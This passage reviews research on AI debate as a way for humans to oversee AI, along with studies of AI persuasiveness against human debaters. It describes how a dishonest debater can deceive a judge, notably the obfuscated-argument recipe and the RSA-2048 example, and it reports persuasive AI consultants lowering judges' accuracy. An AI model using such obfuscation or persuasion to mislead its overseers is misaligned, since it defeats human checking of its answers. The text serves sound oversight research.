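The results are also some evidence against the idea that AI persuades by saying more. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it did at least about as well as the humans, who wrote longer texts. Perhaps GPT-4 could write less because its opponents were ordinary Prolific recruits, writing under a time limit for positions they may not have held. The researchers suggested repeating the experiment with experienced debaters.

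About three-quarters of participants who faced GPT-4 correctly guessed that they were debating an AI. Participants who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who thought it was human. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have guessed that it was a machine because its arguments were good, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

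### Project Debater

IBM built Project Debater to compete in formal debates, where a third party decides the outcome, years before chatbots based on large language models became common. According to the World Economic Forum's *This AI has been debating real humans* (2018), the system assembled its speeches by searching billions of sentences from sources such as Wikipedia and news articles. At its first public demonstration, in San Francisco in June 2018, it found plenty of evidence quickly but sometimes rambled.

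In 2019 the AI system Project Debater faced Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championship, in front of a live audience. Project Debater argued that the government should subsidise preschool, and Natarajan argued that it shouldn't. According to Hot Air (2021), each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave a four-minute opening, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute closing statement. Project Debater presented a lot of research, while Natarajan mostly argued from principle, pointing out that money spent on preschool can't be spent on something else.

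The audience voted before and after the debate, and Natarajan won because he had moved more people to his side. Unlike the participants in the one-to-one experiments, this audience heard each side answer the other. But this was a single debate against a system that is now very old, so it provides almost no evidence of how Natarajan would do against a current one.

### A language model against 20 experienced debaters

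In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn, Oxford-style debates. Five independent raters read an anonymised version of each debate, chose a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 debaters on average score. Because 51.2% of 100 debates is not a whole number, the figure presumably means 256 of the 500 individual verdicts. The margin of error is then roughly 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on how often the raters of the same debate agreed, so the model could have been slightly better or worse than its opponents as a group.

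The model's ranking is also approximate, because 100 debates were shared among 20 people and each human's score came from only about five debates on average. The ranking does show fairly clearly that the model could compete with the humans but was not unbeatable, since five of them scored higher. Stronger models have appeared since and might have ranked higher.

The model generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality. It is therefore unclear how much its presentation contributed to its win rate, which counts raters who checked the arguments carefully the same as any who preferred the model's clear structure to a rambling but better-supported human case.

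Belluzzo and colleagues also asked the raters for their opinions before and after each debate. Raters tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether a human or the model had defended it. The verdicts were therefore somewhat related to persuasion, but the researchers didn't compare them with an answer key.

The earlier *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) also ranked contestants by their results, using 200 matches on 66 Chinese debate motions, partly scored by an automatic judge. It used Elo, a rating system used in chess, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Elo improves on a plain win rate when contestants face opponents of different strengths, but it still depends entirely on who the judges thought had won.

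### DeepDebater and its machine judge

Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim, in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*. Their system, DeepDebater, competes in American policy debate, a school and university activity in which one team proposes a plan and the other attacks it. The teams give eight speeches in total and support their claims with "cards", long quotations from published sources.

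DeepDebater divides this work among many copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. For example, to argue that a plan would cause a recession, one group of copies finds evidence for each step from the plan to the recession. Some copies search a database of more than three million cards, others draft the argument, and a reviewer criticises the draft until it is good enough or the allotted rounds run out.

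Roush and colleagues tested DeepDebater in 20 simulated rounds. It attacked a human-written case in half of them and defended its own case against a human-written attack in the rest. Gemini, Google's language model, read the transcripts and awarded DeepDebater 17 of the 20 rounds.

The figure is much weaker evidence about human contestants than it seems. Roush and colleagues describe the human contribution to these rounds as a written opening speech and don't mention anyone answering the system live. With a speech written in advance, even a good debater couldn't find a weak link in the AI's recession argument and spend the rest of the round attacking it.

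The researchers also gave the same transcripts to two other AI judges. Claude gave DeepDebater 80% of the rounds and GPT-4.1 gave it 83%, though no whole number of wins out of 20 comes to 83%. The broad agreement shows that the high win rate doesn't depend on Gemini alone. But all three judges are language models and may share biases, such as favoring densely packed evidence, which Gemini often praised in its written decisions. Scores from experienced human judges on even a few of the rounds would have been more informative.

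Five expert coaches compared three of DeepDebater's arguments in favour of a plan with three human-written ones, without knowing which were which. They rated the AI's arguments higher for quality, by 4.32 to 3.65 out of 5, and also for accuracy and for summarising the evidence faithfully. So the system can probably write good individual arguments. The coaches didn't judge any complete rounds, and despite the paper's title, the researchers didn't measure whether DeepDebater changed anyone's mind.

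### Changed opinions and perceived winners

The tests use different signs of success, and the same human could do well on one and badly on another.

| Test | Who argued | Who decided the outcome | Did they hear both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Humans and AIs, in separate conversations | The listener, by changing opinion or donating | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | A participant against GPT-4 or another participant | The same participant, by changing opinion | Yes, but they argued for one side |
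| Project Debater | Harish Natarajan against the AI | A live audience, by changing votes | Yes |
| Belluzzo and colleagues | Experienced debaters against Llama 3.1 | Five raters per debate | Yes |
| Roush and colleagues | Human-written speeches against DeepDebater | A language model | Yes |

When success is measured by opinion change, it depends partly on listeners' starting opinions. Someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can move up by only five points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a policy and 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable. If they had recruited only supporters of each policy, the gap between the human experts and the AI would have looked much smaller.

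Asking raters to choose a winner avoids this ceiling, because a rater who has always supported preschool subsidies can still decide that the case against them was better argued. But the experimenters have no agreed answer to check that verdict against, so these results measure how far people changed their minds or whose case a judge preferred, not judge accuracy.

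## Experiments with humans as both debaters and judges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed testing debate in ordinary language without waiting for AI systems that could do it. Two people would play the AI debaters and a third would judge. Designers of computer interfaces use a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine that doesn't exist yet, but in debate experiments everyone knows that the debaters are human.

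The human debaters in these experiments stand in for two AIs and are meant to make the judge's choice as hard as AIs might make it. The experimenters want to know whether the judge chose correctly. The debaters are not human contestants, because neither of them faces an AI.

### What human debaters can imitate

Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the winning strategy for any given task and judge is honest. If the debaters are beginners, the honest side may win only because beginners lie badly. Experimenters therefore have to train the debaters, let them practise against each other and keep the best before measuring the judge. Even then, there may be a better lie that none of the debaters thought of.

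Experts in a subject aren't necessarily good at lying about it. A chemist may have spent 20 years explaining chemistry truthfully and have no practice at making up a false but consistent story. Irving and Askell worried most about debaters being weak at lying but not at arguing honestly, because this would make debate look safer than it is.

Human liars also give themselves away through tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time they need to invent something, but an AI might not. One remedy is to show the judge only a finished transcript, but then the judge can't ask what a word means. In one informal debate at OpenAI, the honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected a misunderstanding of the question. In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, a layperson asked questions throughout, and several other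 people judged the finished transcript. They all identified the honest debater, though a single debate proves very little.

The choice of question matters too. The experimenters must know the answer, the false answer must be plausible, and the full case for the truth must be too long for one debater to write out. The judge must also be able to check some of what the debaters say. If two debaters see a coin land and the judge doesn't, the judge will learn nothing from their argument about whether it was heads.

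### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues met most of these requirements by using science fiction stories. They took questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and chose ones that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and the judge saw only the passages that the debaters quoted.

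Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The software checked the quotations against the story and highlighted them, so the judge knew they were genuine, but anything else a debater wrote could be a lie.

Two debaters might be asked why a captain in a story abandons her ship. Tom, defending the wrong answer, says she feared a mutiny and quotes a line about the crew no longer speaking to her. The quotation is real but comes from the first chapter. Maya, defending the right answer, quotes a later line in which the captain receives an order to leave. The judge can't search the story for other explanations, but doesn't need to if Maya has found the right line.

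The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Michael and colleagues had noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so they hid each pair of speeches from the judge until both were ready.

After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was, could put questions to the debaters, and decided whether to continue. Judges received a score:

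Score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge extended the debate. A judge who extends it twice and ends up 80% sure of the correct answer scores −0.42, or −2.42 if the 80% is on the wrong answer. A judge who says 50% at the start and never extends the debate scores −1. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores, but the researchers ranked them by average score on a leaderboard.

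In the consultancy condition, the single consultant had twice as much space per turn.

| Human debaters or consultants | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

As in the digit experiment, the judges' accuracy is also the honest side's win rate. It couldn't have been much higher than 84%, because some of the questions were faulty. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% from the debaters' ratings of the questions.

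Debates were also less work for the judge. They were about two-thirds as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text. They required two experts instead of one, but if the experts were AIs, running a second copy would probably cost less than paying a human judge for more time.

Judges in consultancy chose correctly 74% of the time, but their average score was worse than the −1 they could have got by declaring themselves undecided at the start. They lost points for every extra round, and confident mistakes lead to large losses under logarithmic scoring. A judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer loses more than four points. Debate judges were also overconfident, as they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

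The gap between 84% and 74% is a rough estimate. It is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and that calculation treats every session as independent, although the same people and stories came up repeatedly. The two conditions also ran over different periods, with debates starting in February 2023 and consultancies in June, and the group of participants changed over time.

The transcripts suggest a plausible reason for debate's advantage over consultancy: an opponent can quote evidence that a dishonest consultant would leave out. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants (judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy), perhaps because GPT-4 rarely quoted anything new and was bad at defending wrong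 answers. No human argued against GPT-4 in any condition.

Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their dishonest debaters might have missed strategies that a capable AI would find. Nearly all their judges also began with no opinion, because the questions were about fictional events, such as why a captain left her ship. Debates might go quite differently on a topic like immigration, where judges often already have opinions.

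### Why earlier debates didn't help

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried debates on the same collection of questions and found no significant improvement in judge accuracy. Michael and colleagues pointed to three differences in design.

First, the earlier debates lasted one or two turns, with at most one refutation. A debater in the last turn could lie without risk of a reply. In the New York University debates, the judge could always ask for another round.

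Second, the judges in the earlier experiments couldn't question the debaters.

Third, the judges could look at the whole story for 90 seconds. A judge who has skimmed the story may trust their own impression of it and pay little attention to the debaters. Judges who can't see the story have to rely on the debate.

These explanations are reasonable but untested, because Michael and colleagues changed all three features together. Their transcripts offer some support for the first explanation. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, which left no time to correct the mistake. However, that is only about eight of roughly 25 debates.

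The third explanation also limits how far the positive result applies. If debate helps only when the judge has no access to the source, it may add less when the judge can do some checking alone, as a programmer reviewing an AI's code usually can.

### When the judge asks the questions

A judge who can ask questions does some of a debater's work. In the captain's story, suppose Maya overlooks the order to leave, and the judge asks, "Did anyone tell her to go?" Maya searches the story again and finds the line, so the judge has helped to find the flaw in Tom's case as well as recognising it. In consultancy, the judge has to find the flaws alone, because there is no opponent to object. Michael and colleagues found a few cases in which careful questioning got the truth out of a dishonest consultant.

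The 2018 debate proposal required judges only to see when a quotation contradicts a claim, which is easier than thinking of a good question. The 84% figure therefore applies to skilled debaters working with a judge who could steer them. A judge who reads a finished transcript might do worse, and so might a model trained to predict verdicts from transcripts. The study had no condition with silent judges, so it didn't measure how much the questions contributed.

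Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest people misread stories, and instead told judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Judges still came to punish obvious lies heavily. This usually helped the honest side, but some dishonest debaters won by persuading the judge that their opponent was the liar.

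### Obfuscated arguments

In an earlier project, researchers at OpenAI looked for ways to make debate fail. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people on physics questions with counterintuitive answers. Whenever dishonest debaters found a trick that worked, the researchers changed the rules to stop it.

Some tricks were easy to stop. Evasive debaters had to commit to a list of explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. Other debaters exploited the scoring. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the prize goes to whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers switched to a scoring rule under which a debater who exaggerates loses more in the other 2% of cases than they gain in the 98%.

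Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose error the honest debater can't locate. They illustrated these with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody is known to have found. In their example, Alice falsely claims that the number is prime, and Bob argues that it isn't.

1. Bob runs a standard test that quickly shows the number isn't prime. The test doesn't reveal the factors.
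2. Alice says that if the number weren't prime, it would have a factor below its square root. She claims that there is none in the lower half of that range and none in the upper half.
3. One of these two claims is false. Bob knows this, but he doesn't know which one, because finding out would mean making progress on a problem that has defeated everyone.
4. He picks a half at random and Alice splits it again. After 20 splits, the chance that he is still following a false claim is about one in a million.
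5. Eventually the range contains a single number, which the judge can check. It isn't a factor, just as Alice said.

Bob could instead offer the proof that his test works. But Alice can reply that one of its steps must be wrong, although she can't say which, just as Bob says about her argument.

The 2018 theory avoided this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob could always find the false half. Real debaters have limits, and Alice can choose the steps that are hardest for Bob to check.

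Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge would probably see through this particular example, because factoring is notoriously difficult and the proof of the test is not. Their physics debates gave judges fewer clues. A dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument without even knowing where it was wrong:

- Choose a smaller claim that would probably be true if your answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
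- Argue that this claim supports your answer.
- Defend the smaller claim in the same way, and keep going.

Suppose Alice has to defend a bridge design that will collapse in a storm. She claims that the force of the wind on the deck will never exceed a certain limit, which may or may not be true. If the claim is false, she has a false premise she can use. If it's true, she moves on to the cables. After ten such claims, she has almost certainly assumed something false, but neither she nor Bob knows which claim it was.

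Even a judge who reasons perfectly may be unable to decide whether an argument is sound if they can check only a few of its steps. Suppose an argument depends on all 200 of its steps and is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one wrong step. The judge picks five steps at random and checks them without error. All five will pass if the argument is sound, but they will also pass 97.5% of the time if it is flawed. Five successful checks therefore raise the chance that the argument is sound from 50% to only 50.6%.

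In the *f*, *r* and *g* model, this is a very low flaw-finding rate, *f*. With *f* = 0.02 and *g* = 0.5, raising the recognition rate *r* from 0.85 to 1 improves accuracy only from 50.7% to 51%. Replacing Bob with a champion human debater wouldn't help either. She might argue eloquently that something is wrong with the bridge, but she has no better idea than Bob of what it is. If eloquence were enough to win, a dishonest debater could also use it against a sound argument.

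The judge could reject every long argument whose opponent alleges a hidden flaw. This would stop Alice's lies but also throw out many true answers. Barnes and Christiano tried writing out honest arguments for their physics questions and found that these were long and fragile too. Two of the arguments had reached around 30 claims when less than half written. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to rule for the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

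This evidence consists of worked examples. Barnes and Christiano said that, as far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied, but they didn't report how often one fooled a judge. They were less sure that the tactic was useful in ordinary free-flowing debates, where a liar can use simpler tactics, such as changing the subject.

Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their questions probably made such arguments harder to build. Both debaters had read the whole story, so if Tom invented a reason for the captain's departure, Maya could usually find a line that contradicted it. For many of the questions people would want to ask a very capable AI, such as whether a new drug will be safe in 20 years, debaters would have no short text in which to find such a contradiction.

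### Prover-estimator debate

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write out her entire argument in a form people could check, as an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras required. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works. To keep debates short, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the error.

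Alice is now the "prover" and Bob the "estimator". The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is to be right.
2. Alice splits her case into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the various combinations of true and false subclaims are, which also gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
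5. She splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

Alice gains points if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named and loses points if it's wrong in the other direction. The protocol compares Bob's estimate with what his next set of estimates implies in the early rounds, and with the human's verdict in the last round. Alice also receives points at the start, and the more Bob believes her answer, the more she receives on average.

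Suppose Alice's false answer depends on ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob says that her answer is certainly wrong and that each subclaim is equally likely to be the culprit. That gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low, and the human checks it. Nine times out of ten it's true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it's false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains

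0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Under the old rules, Bob would have lost because he couldn't find the flaw. Now he only has to admit that he doesn't know where it is, and Alice can't gain an advantage unless she knows more than he does.

### The stability condition

This protection puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it. Bob can give the same estimates as before. Alice picks any subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and gains 0.1. But Bob has flatly denied a true answer and lost only 0.1. He can do this because the answer needs all ten subclaims, so small doubts about each can add up to complete disbelief.

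If the answer needed only six of the ten subclaims to be true, Bob would have to claim that at least five were false. He would then have to give at least one true subclaim a probability of 50% or less, and Alice could gain at least 0.5 by picking it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its correct value,

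P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means the argument is robust. In these examples, ρ is 10 when the answer needs all ten subclaims and 2 when it needs any six of them. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest Alice who finally catches Bob wins back whatever she lost earlier.

The main theorem shows that if Alice has a stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it, she can secure a certain average reward however Bob plays. It also shows that if she often gives false answers, Bob can keep her average below that level, even when her arguments are unstable. So when arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects some true answers but still doesn't reward false ones.

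Debate is poorly suited to mathematical proofs, since one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check the mathematical parts of an argument and debate could handle the rest. Debate is better suited to a claim supported by many separate experiments, because the claim can still hold if a few of them are wrong.

The first version of the theorem mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as authors, found the error and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

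### What remains unproven

Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain-language account of the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) proposed building such arguments from independent pieces of evidence. But they asked whether a human judge could tell if the evidence really is independent. Three newspaper reports of the same accident, for instance, may all rely on one witness.

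In the comments on that post, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. Her original problem was how to tell a long, fragile, honest argument from a dishonest one that looks the same, and the new protocol rejects both. She also suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have found sturdier arguments from independent evidence.

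The theorem's guarantee about Bob is also far from practice. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists and puts an upper limit on the computation he needs, but its method for constructing him requires the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The limit includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is attractive only if Alice splits each claim into very few parts. The theorem also assumes that the human's final verdict is correct and, like the 2018 proposal, that the two debaters have similar abilities.

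Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with the protocol on QuALITY questions, without humans judging the final claims. They reported that it consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and blamed a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training teaches. Their debaters started from a model with only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the models may have been too weak to split a claim sensibly. They also trained Bob to match the verdicts of an AI checker instead of playing against Alice for points, which departs from the game in the theorem.

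Barnes and Irving both wanted more experiments with people. Irving thought that most studies since 2018 had been too small to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted researchers to ask whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline. By that standard, the most important result from New York University is that judges got 16% of debates wrong.

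## Human judges of debates between AI models

In the New York University experiment, debate stopped helping judges when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got a very different result with GPT-4-Turbo, a slightly newer model. Both models are now long outdated, but later experiments reused much of the 2024 design.

### Judging a story from quotations

Khan and colleagues used the same collection of science fiction stories, again hid the stories from the judges, and gave each question two possible answers. For each turn, the AI wrote 16 versions of its argument and used the one that GPT-4-Turbo rated most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words.

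The judges had much more practice than most experiment participants. Thirty recruits worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks, and 21 stayed on for the final test. The researchers selected judges by how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with each other, rather than by whether their verdicts matched an answer key.

These judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 78% of the time after a consultancy. They chose correctly 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers.

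Some judges could question the debaters between rounds, while others only read a finished transcript. The two groups were equally accurate, at least on these stories.

When judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations. In the *f* and *r* model, this corresponds to a low flaw-finding rate, so the same judges might have scored above 88% with better debaters. However, the 953 test judgements covered only 47 questions, and a few unusually easy ones could have raised the score.

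### Why more persuasive debaters can help the judge

More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. This seems odd, because when two copies of the same model debate, the one arguing for the wrong answer also becomes more persuasive.

Khan and colleagues explained it by giving each model two Elo ratings, *C* for when it defends the correct answer and *I* for when it defends the incorrect one. When a model debates itself, the ratings predict that

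P(judge picks the correct answer) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*I* − *C*)/400))

The judge's expected accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings. To take invented ratings as an example, if a weak model has *C* = 50 and *I* = −50, the judge should be right 64% of the time. If a stronger model has *C* = 300 and *I* = 100, the judge should be right 76% of the time. The stronger model is much better at arguing for the wrong answer, but its advantage in arguing for the right answer is even larger. In the experiment, the gap widened as debaters became more persuasive.

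A more persuasive consultant can make judges less accurate, because there is no honest opponent who could improve at the same time. Suppose judges believe a consultant 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If it is right half the time, the judges' accuracy is (90 + 60)/2 = 75%. If a more persuasive consultant raises those figures to 95% and 60%, accuracy falls to 67.5%. If judges always believed the consultant, their accuracy would be 50%.

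The widening gap between *C* and *I* may not generalize. Companies had trained these models to be honest, and the models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, although the researchers adjusted their instructions to reduce this. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a tendency to avoid lying that a deceptive AI wouldn't have. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested for the same pattern on a wider range of questions. Stronger debaters still raised accuracy, but by less, and the honest side's advantage didn't clearly grow with skill.

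Neither team tested whether human judges also do better as debaters improve. The human judges' 88% accuracy came only from debates between copies of the most persuasive version of GPT-4-Turbo.

### How much depends on verified quotations

The software again marked genuine quotations, which probably helps explain why skill favoured the honest side. A skilled honest debater can search the whole story for the line that settles the question, but even a skilled dishonest debater can quote only lines that happen to be misleading.

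Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, because lying became easier. Accuracy was highest when they could only quote, so the debaters' own words helped the dishonest side more than the honest side.

Khan and colleagues expected that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater would make up another version of the story, and a judge who hadn't read the original would have no way to expose it. They thought other subjects might have their own forms of evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

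### Debates without a hidden text

The experiments by Carro and colleagues, which the NeurIPS machine learning conference accepted in 2026, used no hidden text or verified quotations. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and the judges were English speakers recruited through Prolific. The researchers kept the answers of 507 participants across five versions of the experiment. Each participant read only one debate or took part in only one consultancy.

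The debates concerned ten technologies and discoveries, with ten specific questions about each. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept the numbers with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between two specific statements:

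- In the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market.
- In the 1970s the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flight, then decided that it wasn't viable.

The judges chose an answer, rated their confidence, read three rounds of debate and chose again. In one debate, the honest AI pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976 and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973. The other AI replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The researchers had told the judges not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which AI to believe.

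| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). Consultancy made people considerably more confident but no more accurate.

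In another version, 89 participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as in the main version. This might mean they had revised their general belief, but the confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%, so they might also have been guessing.

### Is 57.6% better than guessing?

In the main debate group, 53 of the 92 judges answered correctly, compared with about 46 expected from coin tosses. Coin tosses would miss 46 by at least seven, in either direction, about one time in six, so this group's result alone doesn't show that people judged better than chance.

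The low starting point also makes the gain look more impressive. Because 54 people began with the wrong answer and 38 with the right one, people changing their minds at random would have improved the average. But if the 23 people who switched had done so at random, 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 away from it. Instead, 19 moved to the right answer and 4 away from it, so the debates probably helped people tell the answers apart.

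In two of the other versions, a total of 232 people read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with anyone. Adding them to the 92 gives 324 judges, of whom 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% afterwards. If the verdicts were independent, guessing would very rarely produce 58.6% in a group this large. But they concern only ten technologies, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. It still suggests that laypeople judged these debates better than chance, by roughly nine points.

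The comparison with consultancy is less reliable. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which is within sampling error for groups of this size. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, partly because a larger share of its members held a true general belief (48 of 80, compared with 47 of 92).

The result also depends on what people believed beforehand. Debate raised accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who started with a false general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who started with a true one, though neither change is significant on its own. If everyone had started with a false belief, overall accuracy after debate would probably have been below 50%.

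That is a rather poor result, since many of the false statements implied that nobody had ever confirmed a planet outside the solar system or sent a civilian into space. The researchers wrote the statements and did not have experts check them. The questions required knowledge but very little reasoning, and it is unclear how the same people would have done with a long technical argument.

### Confidence, voting and discussion

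Judges were more often correct when they were more confident. Carro and colleagues combined verdicts from the main debate group and the group that went on to deliberate with other people, and found that 61.3% were correct. Among judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74.0% of verdicts were correct, and among those at least 85% confident, 75.0% were. But only 27.6% of verdicts met the 85% threshold, so anyone who relied on those alone would need another way to settle the remaining questions.

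The trained judges in the 2024 story experiment did better on this measure too. They were at least 75% sure of 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

Carro and colleagues also tested majority voting by sorting existing participants who had read a debate on the same question into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and in 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

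Most of the advantage of voting over individual verdicts is simple arithmetic. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.586, the figure for all 324 judges, this gives 62.8%, almost exactly what the researchers found.

By the same formula, voting can make judges less accurate. If each judge is right 44% of the time, a majority of three is right about 41% of the time. In the experiment, groups in which most members began with a false general belief reached 41.7% accuracy after the debate, while groups in which most began with a true one reached 83.3%. The overall figure of 62.5% is the average of these two results, because the researchers formed 36 groups of each kind.

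Discussion made participants more confident without clearly improving their accuracy. In one version, participants talked over the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each participant discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and average confidence again rose by five points.

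### Controversial claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. They screened 650 people and recruited 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges had to decide whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers.

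GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant. It had relevant sources to cite, and judges could ask questions during the three rounds. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

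The paper's abstract reports accuracy improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which are the gaps in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy. The sceptics' smaller gap could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

The two groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, so their similar gains are weak evidence that debate works equally well whatever people believe. Someone who strongly supports masks may wrongly reject the claim about cloth masks, while a sceptic may accept it. The experiment therefore compared people with different outlooks more than it compared people who were right with people who were wrong. Carro and colleagues' participants with false general beliefs, who started at 20% accuracy, were a harder test.

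Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between how sure a judge was and whether the judge was right. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

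### Keeping a right answer

In both experiments without a hidden text, people corrected wrong answers about as often after a consultancy as after a debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer before a debate changed to the right one (35%), as did 16 of the 39 who started with the wrong answer before a consultancy (41%).

The difference was among people who started with the right answer. Only 4 of 38 (11%) abandoned it after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 (44%) after a consultancy. These samples are small, but Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges show the same pattern. They abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, and moved from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15% of each.

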